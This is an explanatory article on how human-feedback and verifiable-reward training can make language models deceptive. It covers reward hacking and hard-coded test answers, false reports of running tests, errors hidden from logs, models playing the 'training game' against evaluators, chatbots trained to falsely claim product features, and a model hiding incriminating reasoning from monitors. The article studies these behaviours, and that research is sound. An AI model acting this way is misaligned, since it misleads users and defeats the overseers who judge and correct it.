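# Human-Feedback and Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning as Sources of Deceptive Behavior in AI

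## Two kinds of reward and what counts as deception

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring output more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the score has two main sources. In human-feedback training (RLHF), the score comes from people's judgments of the model's answers. In verifiable-reward training (RLVR), a program called a checker computes the score, for example by running tests on code or comparing an answer with a key. Either score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the developers want. A model can raise it without doing what they want, which researchers call reward hacking. Deception becomes a concern when output raises the reward by giving somebody a false belief.

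### One coding task, scored twice

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the mean of the two middle values if the count is even, so the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. An easy mistake is to return one of the two middle values instead of their mean.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the human-feedback procedure behind InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Contractors first write sample answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Then come the comparisons: the model produces several median functions and a labeler ranks them. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such rankings to predict which output a labeler would prefer. In its usual form it gives each answer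 a single number $r$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A two-point lead corresponds to winning about 88 percent of comparisons. In the last stage, the model answers fresh prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then shifts the model toward higher-scoring answers, limiting the size of each step. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the updated model and repeat the last two stages.

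OpenAI's team hired 40 contractors and gathered rankings on about 33,000 prompts. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so nobody looks at the median function when it is rewarded. The reward is a reward model's estimate of what a labeler would have liked. This reward can be wrong in two ways. The labeler may have preferred a well-commented function with a confident explanation to a terse correct one, without trying it on a list of four numbers. Or the reward model may have learned the wrong pattern from sound rankings. In both cases, comments and confidence are rewarded even when the code is wrong.

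A verifiable-reward run has no labeler and no reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model samples 16 answers, each consisting of a chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) and a final solution. For code, the checker runs the solution against preset test cases. A small extra reward rule covers formatting. The update algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares every answer with the others in its group:

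$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 median functions pass, each of those earns 1 and the other 12 earn 0, leaving formatting aside. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update makes the passing answers, including their reasoning, more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect. Apart from the formatting rule, DeepSeek placed no constraint on the reasoning, so a muddled chain of thought that ends in a passing function gets the same reward as a sound one.

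If every list in the test suite has an odd length, the faulty function passes every time. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), counts the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of verifiable rewards, but it is a little too generous in treating incorrect solutions that pass as their only failure mode. Checkers also reject correct answers, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They model both errors as noise with fixed rates, which a training run can correct for. The accepted wrong answers matter more for deception, and noise may be the wrong way to model them, because a gap in a test suite is there on every attempt and a model that finds it once by chance can learn to use it again.

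The two procedures have much in common. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, keeps the objective of human-feedback training but replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. The update algorithm and the use of chain of thought are separate choices. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to reason at length and updated them with GRPO, but took the reward from a preference model, as in human-feedback training. A difference in honesty between an early chatbot and a later reasoning model may therefore not come from the change in reward, since the later model also reasons at length and usually differs in size and skill.

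### Two meanings of "outcome-based"

Writers often call verifiable-reward training "outcome-based", which is the meaning intended here, but the term has an older meaning that also covers some training on human feedback. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts outcome-based feedback, which scores the final result, with process-based feedback, which scores each step on the way. This distinction does not depend on who does the scoring. Ought, a research organization that argued for supervising process, lists a search engine tuned to win high ratings from its users as an outcome-based system. InstructGPT is also outcome-based in this sense, because its labelers ranked finished outputs.

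The older contrast does reflect a real difference. Uesato and colleagues trained models on grade-school math problems and found that rewarding only the final answer gave nearly the same rate of wrong answers as imitating human solutions (23.5 against 22.3 percent). But among the solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8 percent contained a faulty step under the first method and 11.4 percent under the second. The raters disagreed often enough that the exact figures deserve little weight. In one case, a model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day". A labeler who sees only the final answer would miss that error, just as a program would.

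From here on, "outcome-based" has the narrower meaning: an automated check scores the result.

### Judges that are neither people nor tests

Much training now falls between the two procedures. No program can test whether a story is good or a medical explanation clear, and human labels are slow and expensive, so developers use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output, often against a rubric of written criteria. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, built one for creative writing. Given two texts, the judge writes principles suited to the request, critiques both texts, and then scores each from 0 to 10. *Writing-Zero* calls the result a verifiable reward. The scoring is automated, but the judge learned its standards from human preference pairs, and because it reads prose, prose can sway it. When the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce sample critiques,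 that model favored whichever text came first about 60 percent of the time.

An AI judge is therefore about as cheap and fast as a checker but has weaknesses similar to a human labeler's. For example, Jia and colleagues mention that writing models trained against preference-trained reward models often append long explanations of how well the text meets the request, even where it does not. Adding such an explanation would not change the result of a unit test.

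Even "human feedback" may not come directly from humans. After its verifiable-reward runs, DeepSeek added a stage meant to fit its model to human preferences. Another of the company's language models, DeepSeek-V3, judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness reward model for that stage. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

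DeepSeek published its training recipe, but for current frontier models the mix of rewards is known only in outline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning but does not break down the rewards. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection", and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, also without proportions. When such a model misleads somebody, an outsider cannot tell from the developer's documents which reward, if any, led it to do so. Tracing the behavior to a reward more clearly requires experiments in which researchers set the reward themselves.

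### Four things that go by the name of deception

A coding agent, a model that can open files and run commands, can go wrong on the median task in at least four ways. Discussions of AI dishonesty often treat these as the same thing.

Here, deception means output that gives a person a false belief and that training favored, or the model chose, because it has that effect. If the agent forgets about even-length lists and hands over a faulty function, the user may believe that the function works. This is not deception, because the user's false belief is not why the agent made the mistake.

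Cheating alone does not count as deception. Suppose the agent opens the test file, finds three lists with their expected medians, and writes a function that looks up those three answers. During training, this would be a clear case of reward hacking. But if the agent tells the user that it hard-coded the expected values, the user knows what they have been given. The checker accepted a function it should have rejected, but it can't be deceived because it has no beliefs.

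A false report is an untrue statement by the model about its own work, knowledge or actions. For example, an agent writes "I ran the tests and they all pass" without having run any. Whether this is deception depends on why the model wrote it. Training may have rewarded such sentences because they were convincing enough to earn a high score from a person or reward model, or the model may only be reproducing how programmers' messages tend to end. The transcript looks the same in both cases, which explains much of the dispute over the evidence.

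Concealment is a gap between what the model did or represents internally and what it reveals in its answer, its chain of thought or its reply to a direct question. Here the agent hard-codes the three values, describes its work as "a standard sorting-based solution", and says no when the user asks whether it looked at the tests. This is the clearest candidate for deception of the four, but as with the others, it counts only if the gap exists because it misleads. A summary may leave things out simply because it is short. Uesato and colleagues also cautioned in 2022 that written reasoning need not represent the computation inside the network, so a chain of thought that never mentions the test file is weak evidence of an effort to hide it.

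The four can change independently, so a single "deception rate" would obscure results like the following. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but slightly more prone to inventing facts. It also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding tasks, but that Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to do so.

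### The prediction, and what changed after it

Well before most of this evidence existed, alignment researchers predicted that models trained to win human approval would learn to deceive the people who judge them, since a judge who can be fooled will reward work that only looks good. Ought worried about proxy objectives that do not fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good", and expected capable systems to exploit the difference wherever that was the easier route to a high evaluation. Uesato and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that manipulates its users to raise their reported satisfaction. The prediction concerns work that the judge cannot or does not check, so human feedback could still make models more truthful on other tasks. In early results on tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where the labeler can check the output against the source, Ouyang and colleagues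 found that InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3.

Training practice then shifted toward automatic rewards. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and later that year *Tulu 3* gave verifiable-reward training its name. In January 2025 *DeepSeek-R1* showed how much a model could improve with automatic rewards alone. The average score of the version trained only on such rewards rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in its reasoning training because it considered them prone to reward hacking at scale. On a narrow reading of the approval prediction, removing the fallible judge should have removed much of the danger.

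Reports of dishonest models continued nonetheless, and many of them, including reports of OpenAI's o3 fabricating actions, concern models whose training included rewards for correct results. This later evidence may confirm the prediction, since human judges and models that imitate them still supplied part of the reward. It may also extend the prediction to any reward that a false output can earn, whatever its source. Or the dishonesty may have other causes, such as the imitation of human speech.

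## What theory predicts about each kind of reward

Two essays did much to spread the approval prediction, and both claim more than its short version suggests. Paul Christiano, who helped develop human-feedback training, begins *What failure looks like* (2019) by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure over short periods from goals that are not. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping those that work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals. He expects people to set up proxies for what they care about, and strong optimization to make the proxies diverge from it. In one of his examples,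 law enforcement tries to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, and ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

Christiano's proxies include opinions, such as reported life satisfaction, but also profit, which no judge assigns. Companies in his story maximize profit and still end up manipulating consumers, because manipulation raises profit. His argument therefore concerns measurable proxies in general, including human approval.

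The second half of the essay describes a different route to deception. Training searches over many possible policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would score well on almost any objective, because a high score would get it deployed and trusted. Its good behavior would misrepresent its aims even if every reward were accurate, so replacing a fallible judge with a perfect checker would not remove this risk. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such policies. Many different goals lead to influence-seeking, which makes training more likely to find a policy that does it. But training changes policies gradually, and it might settle on a good one before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to raise the score.

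Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. She assumes that the training method works well enough to make Alex a creative planner, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety measures. Alex learns that it is a model in training and learns what its evaluators know and like. The evaluators make systematic errors, so in some episodes a false or flattering answer gets more reward than an honest one. Training pushes Alex toward whatever strategy collects the extra reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". She writes that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have gotten more reward for lying about heliocentrism than for reporting it.

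In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra argues that better evaluators would not give honesty an advantage over playing the training game. She imagines a series of evaluations in which sixth graders judge how honestly Alex talks to third graders, ninth graders judge how it talks to sixth graders, and so on. Alex could still work out who the best-informed evaluators available to Magma are and behave as if they were always watching, which would leave it free to exploit their mistakes. Even if Magma removed every episode in which dishonesty earns more reward, honesty and the training game would only earn the same reward.

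When Cotra says that the process "incentivizes" the training game, she means that this strategy would earn more reward than the alternatives. Her essay mostly leaves open whether training would actually find the strategy, and much depends on that. Some researchers told her that honesty might be simpler or more natural to learn, so training might settle on it even if it earned slightly less reward. She was not convinced, but no experiment on the models of 2022 could have settled this, since by her own account they lacked the understanding of their situation that the strategy requires.

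### Whether "human feedback" already included automated rewards

Cotra's "human feedback on diverse tasks" includes training on verifiable rewards, although the name suggests otherwise. She defines it as "reinforcement learning on human feedback and other metrics of performance". Alex's rewards can come from human judgments, a game engine or the outputs of other models. When Alex writes software, Magma rewards it according to how efficiently the code runs and whether an interpreter, a compiler or a human reviewer finds bugs. Evaluators may also rely entirely on an automated score, such as the points earned in a game.

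In a footnote, Cotra says she expects powerful models to learn from a mixture of human and automated signals, but she concentrates on the human part because that is where researchers disagreed. She reports that many of them already accepted that fully automated rewards carry a high risk of misalignment, but were mostly optimistic about human feedback. She agrees that adding human feedback is better than relying on automated signals alone. Her essay *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* warns that a capable model trained to maximize a simple metric, such as quarterly profit, might tamper with the instruments that measure it and deceive people in the process.

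The prediction therefore clearly covers a model trained partly on unit tests and partly on preferences, as most of the models in later reports of dishonesty were. Training on automated rewards alone is outside Cotra's definition, though she thought it riskier. Christiano and Cotra expected trouble from automated rewards as well as from human judges.

But the mechanism Cotra describes in most detail depends on human judgment. Flattery, political bias and a preference for confident answers all involve a person judging wrongly. For rewards that bypass human judgment, her examples are mainly security holes, such as editing the logs that evaluators read or altering the scores they record, and she calls these more speculative. So dishonesty in a model trained with a checker is consistent with her general warning but doesn't confirm her account of how dishonesty arises. The warning is also so broad,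 covering any imperfect reward, that almost any dishonest model will seem to support it. Only a comparison between rewards can show what the human judge contributes.

### A rater who sees only the log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved part of the approval argument as a theorem. They assume nearly ideal conditions for human-feedback training, with one competent rater, fixed preferences and unlimited comparisons, except that the rater sees only part of what happened, such as a camera image or a log, and has to infer the rest.

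Write $s$ for everything that happens in one run of a task, $G(s)$ for its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ for what the rater observes. The rater assigns each possible run $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ and judges by the average:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

A reward model fitted to this rater's comparisons learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. Training then raises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the policy's average value as the rater sees it, while the developers want to raise $J$, its true average value. Let $\bar{E}^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a run, counting zero for runs that the rater gets right or underestimates, and let $\bar{E}^-$ be the average underestimate in the same sense. Then

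$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Unless the policy that is truly best is also the one that looks best, switching from the first to the second lowers $J$ and raises $J_{\text{obs}}$, so the left side of the equation grows. Overestimation must therefore rise, underestimation must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when overestimation rises and the policy looks better as a result. They call it *overjustification* when the agent reduces underestimation by sacrificing true value to be seen doing well.

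One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards the error messages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the installation works half the time and is worth 10 to the user when it does. A failure is worth −2 if the log shows the error, because the user can read the message and fix the problem, and −6 if the error is hidden. A log without errors could mean either success or a hidden failure, and the rater believes that success is 80 percent likely. The rater therefore values a log without errors at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.8.

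The agent can also print a full report that proves what happened. This subtracts 1 point for the user's time, whether or not the installation works. The three methods compare as follows, averaged over success and failure.

| Agent's method | True value $J$ | Value to the rater $J_{\text{obs}}$ | Overestimation $\bar{E}^+$ | Underestimation $\bar{E}^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave errors in the log | 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
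| Hide errors | 2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Print a full report | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the errors in the log gives the user the most real value, but hiding them looks much better to the rater. Hiding them is deceptive inflation because it raises overestimation from 0 to 6.4 while the user loses 2 points of real value. If a developer prevents the hiding and the rater stays as suspicious as before, the full report looks best instead, at 3 against 2.4. Choosing the full report is overjustification because the user loses a point of real value to give the rater certainty.

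The result depends on what the rater believes. If the rater learns that the agent always hides errors, a clean log carries no information, so the rater puts the chance of success at 50 percent and values the log at 2, less than the 3 that a full report earns. With these numbers, hiding errors beats a full report only while a rater who sees a clean log puts the chance of success above about 56 percent. Lang and colleagues explore a correction that builds a model of the rater's beliefs into the training procedure, but a developer would have to know those beliefs fairly well to use it.

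The incentive to hide errors does not depend on having a human rater. A script could replace the rater, searching the log for the word "error" and awarding 10 if it finds none and −2 if it finds one. Leaving errors in the log would then earn 4 on average, and hiding them would earn 10. The script has no beliefs, but it rewards hiding by a wider margin than the rater did. The equation also holds for any other score that replaces the rater's estimate, if it is on the same scale as the true value. A human rater makes it possible to gain reward by creating a false belief. With the script, a user who later reads the clean log may form the same false belief, but that belief plays no part in the reward.

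### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

The rater and the script both accept failed work. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that automated scoring can also discourage honesty even when every mark is accurate. Suppose a checker gives 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses right with probability $p$ scores $p$ on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. Even at $p = 0.2$, when four guesses in five are wrong, guessing scores higher on average.

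DeepSeek's group comparison turns this difference into a training signal. If 3 of 16 sampled answers are lucky guesses, each of them gets an advantage of about +2.08. The other 13, whether they are wrong answers or "I don't know", each get about −0.48, so the update discourages both equally.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, a guess earns

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

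With $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.2$ this comes to −0.6, so the honest answer scores higher. Guessing breaks even at $p = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90 percent. For a model with a 20 percent chance of being right, a penalty of 0.25 is enough to give guessing and the honest answer the same expected score. The remedy is easy to apply to questions with an answer key, but it works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

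Guessing is a milder fault than bluffing. A wrong guess earns no reward, so training favors guessing only because some guesses turn out right. A bluff is rewarded despite being false, so training favors bluffing only if the checker misses enough false claims. Right-or-wrong marking also gives a model no reason to sound certain, because a program that reads only the number gives "Probably 42" and "42" the same mark. Such a checker can train a model to stop abstaining without training it to state its guesses confidently. If the model sounds confident anyway, the cause may be raters who like that tone or the text from which the model first learned.

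Kalai and colleagues also show that the objectives used in that first stage would lead language models to generate some errors even if the training text contained none. When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right title or year. Some false statements can therefore be explained without any reward from a judge or a checker.

### Remedy or the same problem

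Practitioners, including DeepSeek, often treat verifiable rewards as a solution to the weaknesses of human feedback. Verifiable rewards do avoid some of those weaknesses. Flattery and fatigue do not affect a test suite, and a deterministic test gives the same result every time, while two labelers often disagree. In her appendices, Cotra similarly expected that requiring a model to supply proofs or demonstrations would probably work well in mathematics and physics, but she doubted that it would work in policy or economics, where decisive proofs are rarely available.

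*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes human preferences, AI judgments and programmatic checks as three ways of compressing a complex goal into a small signal. It rejects the idea that the source of the reward makes the essential difference. Under all three, different behaviors receive the same score. For example, sound and muddled reasoning score the same when both reach the right answer. Optimization then moves the model toward whichever behavior is easier to produce.

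The survey still predicts that different rewards will encourage different tricks. It associates wordiness and flattery with human and AI feedback, and fabricated reasoning with verifiable rewards. It lists rewritten tests and doctored logs under coding agents and other systems that can act on their surroundings. Calling these behaviors "one phenomenon" therefore doesn't settle which reward encourages false statements to people, which is the question here. A shared structure also doesn't imply equal danger. Every proxy leaves a gap between what it rewards and what was intended, but a model may have far fewer chances to learn to exploit a checker that wrongly accepts one answer in ten thousand than a labeler who is fooled one time in ten. The survey's compression hypothesis doesn't estimate the size of either gap.

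Another survey, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), defines deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it leads a receiver to a belief inconsistent with the sender's own, and the receiver then acts reasonably on that belief in a way that benefits the sender. The receiver may be a person or another AI system. An AI judge qualifies but a unit test does not, so a faulty function that passes a test deceives nobody until someone relies on it. The survey lists badly specified rewards among the causes of deception, along with imitation of deceptive behavior in training data, which would operate before any reward is given.

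### What false acceptances do to training

The harm a leaky checker does depends on how its false acceptances interact with learning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this mathematically, assuming a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, called hacks. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The reward depends only on $p$, so training can raise $p$ steadily while $q$ rises too. Correctness falls once the loss from the growing share of hacks exceeds the gain from more acceptances.

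Two effects determine whether $q$ grows. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so the more common they are, the more training reinforces them. Moya and colleagues call this *hack bias*. The second effect, *leakage*, comes from overlap between what the model learns in different cases. An update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may also favor hacks over correct answers, or correct answers over hacks.

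In a toy model with three possible responses (one correct, one hack, one rejected), each with its own adjustable parameter, their condition is that the hacked share grows only if $q$ is above one half. A rare hack therefore fades and a common one takes over, although the checker gives both the same reward. Real networks share parameters across responses, which can move the threshold. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness improved when hacks started at 10 percent of accepted answers, improved and then declined when they started at 30 percent, and declined throughout the recorded run when they started at 50 percent.

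They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace sequences of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that the checker accepted. After 20 rounds of training with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of all its answers were correct. However, the researchers had first taught the model from examples in which hacks were as common as correct answers. The experiment therefore shows how far a hack can spread once a model has learned it, but not how often an ordinary model would find one by itself.

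Another of their results is that no monitoring program can tell from the training record alone whether some accepted answers were secretly wrong. Even if a developer keeps every prompt, answer, score and parameter update from a run, the record looks the same either way, because the checker gives right and wrong accepted answers the same score. A rising reward curve is therefore not evidence of honest work. The proof excludes outside knowledge of what a correct answer is, which a programmer can supply by reading the code, so modest independent checking can provide evidence that the record can't. In the digit experiment, a correction based on audits of a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2 percent.

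### Three accounts and their predictions

These arguments support three accounts of the dishonesty that researchers have found since 2023. On the approval account, deception arises because the reward comes from a judge who can be fooled. This is narrower than what Christiano and Cotra wrote, since it covers only the part of their case that concerns judgment. On the general proxy account, deception arises wherever a false output scores better than an honest one, whoever or whatever does the scoring. On the other-mechanism account, much of the dishonesty has other causes, such as errors that begin in pretraining, imitation of how people write, or a model's lack of access to its earlier reasoning.

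Replacing the human judge would help distinguish the three accounts. A perfect checker separates the two reward accounts from the third, because it never rewards false outputs. A checker that sometimes passes false outputs separates the approval account from the general proxy account, because those outputs can be rewarded without fooling anyone. An AI judge that reads only the final answer does little to separate those two, because it can be persuaded and does not see most of the work.

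Even a perfect checker of code does not score the message that comes with the code, so an agent that writes "all tests pass" without running them is neither rewarded nor penalized for that sentence. The reward accounts therefore predict that training will not increase such false reports by rewarding them, but they do not predict that existing ones will disappear. For this reason, the predictions below are about how the rate of false reports changes during training, compared with the same model beforehand. They leave out the effects of any other training on human or AI judgments.

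| Account | Perfect checker | Leaky checker | AI judge that reads only the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Training adds no deception. | The model learns to exploit gaps in the checks but does not become more misleading toward people. | Persuasive false answers increase, because the judge can be fooled. |
| General proxy | Bluffs earn nothing. Guessing still increases if "I don't know" scores zero. | False outputs that pass the check can increase without any judge, most readily where they are already common. | False answers increase where they sound right and the judge cannot verify them. Hidden faults in the work go unpunished. |
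| Other-mechanism | False reports continue at about their earlier rate. | The rate does not depend on the size of the leak. | The rate stays about the same and changes mainly with the training text or with access to earlier reasoning. |

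## Experiments that reward human approval

The most direct test of the approval account is to train a model with human approval as the only reward and compare it with the same model before that training. Both reward accounts predict that the model will make more false statements afterwards, while the other-mechanism account predicts about the same number.

### A shop assistant rated before the purchase

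In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping chatbots. In each scenario, a customer can choose among three products and needs one with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of each product's features, while the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. Some entries read "not specified", in which case the honest answer is that the chatbot doesn't know.

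A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. The researchers trained on 10,000 of these comparisons for each task, using either a reward model and PPO or a method that learns directly from the comparisons. The simulated customer chose before learning what the product was really like, so it could not tell a false "yes, it has 8K" from a true one.

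Liang and colleagues call this human-feedback training, although Llama-3.1-70B stood in for human raters throughout. They compared its preferences with people's in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a majority vote doesn't show whether some customers would have preferred a frank "no".

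The team scored each purchase by its worth to the customer. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product's score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. After PPO training, customers rated their satisfaction with the Llama-2-7b chatbot at an average of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their purchases scored an average of −0.71.

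*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, examined the chatbots' statements themselves. It used the cheapest product in each scenario and changed only the chatbot's table entry for the feature the customer wanted. The figures below are the percentages of replies in which the chatbot claimed the product had that feature.

| Entry in the chatbot's table | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
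|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

Before training, Llama-3-8b wrongly claimed a missing feature about one time in eight. Afterwards it did so two times in three.

A chatbot might make such claims because training has muddled its grasp of the products. To test this, Liang and colleagues built a measure of indifference to truth, which they named the Bullshit Index after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that disregards truth. They ask the model directly whether the product has the feature and record the probability $p$ that it gives to "yes". Then they record its claim to the customer, $y$, as 1 for "has it" and 0 for "lacks it". The index is

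$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Take four televisions to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it claims 8K for the first two only, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims 8K for the first and third, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. If it claims 8K for exactly the two that it believes lack it, the correlation is −1 and the index is 0 again, because a consistent liar's claims also depend on what the liar believes.

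Human-feedback training raised the index by 0.285, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth about the products, more than confused about them. They concede that the probability of a single word is an imperfect measure of belief. The index is also undefined if a chatbot claims the feature for every product, and training pushed both models in that direction. The plain counts in the table are therefore the stronger evidence. Together, the counts and the index show behavior close to deception as defined here. Training favored the false claims because the judge believed them, but the judge was a language model rather than a person.

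The same study found more paltering, meaning true statements chosen to mislead. One trained chatbot, asked for a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, recommended the cheapest one as an option that "may meet your requirement" and praised its cord and bagless design, though the chatbot's table did not specify whether it had the filter. Paltering, as labeled by another language model, rose by 57.8 percent in the shopping task. It rose by only about 8 percent across 100 other assistant roles and 4 percent on political questions, so the effect was mostly limited to tasks like the one used in training. These counts are less reliable than those for false claims, because when ten people judged whether the same reply contained paltering, their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

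### Ratings given after the purchase

If the false claims earn reward because the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out, then delaying the rating until the outcome is known should remove much of that reward. Liang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the simulated customer chooses a product, learns whether it has the required feature, and only then rates the service.

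Write $s$ for what the product is really like and $U(s)$ for its worth to the customer. Leaving aside the choice between products, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{before}} = \sum_s b(s \mid \text{conversation})\,U(s) \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

where $b$ is the customer's belief after the conversation and $P$ is the probability that the simulation assigns to each outcome. The chatbot's words can change $b$ but not $P$. Suppose it persuades a customer that a television is 90 percent likely to have 8K, when it doesn't. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gets −1. An early rating rewards the persuasion and a late one punishes it.

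With late ratings, the average value of purchases from the PPO-trained Llama-2-7b chatbot rose from −0.71 to +0.18, while satisfaction fell from 0.97 to 0.41. The simulation did not have to be very good, since purchases were still worth 0.12 on average when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes instead of Llama-3.1-70B.

The researchers then let 200 real people shop with two versions of Llama-3-8b, one trained on early ratings and the other on late ones.

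| Measure | Trained on early ratings | Trained on late ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average worth of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Real shoppers were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is the best evidence in the two papers that the learned behavior misleads people and not just a simulated judge. But these scores measure misleading output only indirectly, because a chatbot can improve them by telling fewer falsehoods, steering people toward better bargains, or steering them away from buying at all. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much worse off training on early ratings had left real shoppers.

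Late ratings fall between approval and an automated checker. A judge still reads the chatbot's prose and assigns the reward, but it also knows the outcome, which the prose cannot change and which a program could have looked up in this shop. The result suggests that the harm came more from what the judge did not know than from having a judge at all. This fits the approval account and the general proxy account equally well, because an automated score that ignored the outcome would have rewarded the same false claims.

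Ratings given after the outcome can still reward falsehoods that the outcome doesn't expose. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot's table lists two, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on these late ratings calls the $950 machine "the only option that meets your requirement". The customer buys it, finds that it has adjustable racks and has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the chatbot's statement is false. The customer learned only about the machine they bought, so their rating could not reflect the cheaper one.

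### Users who can be won over

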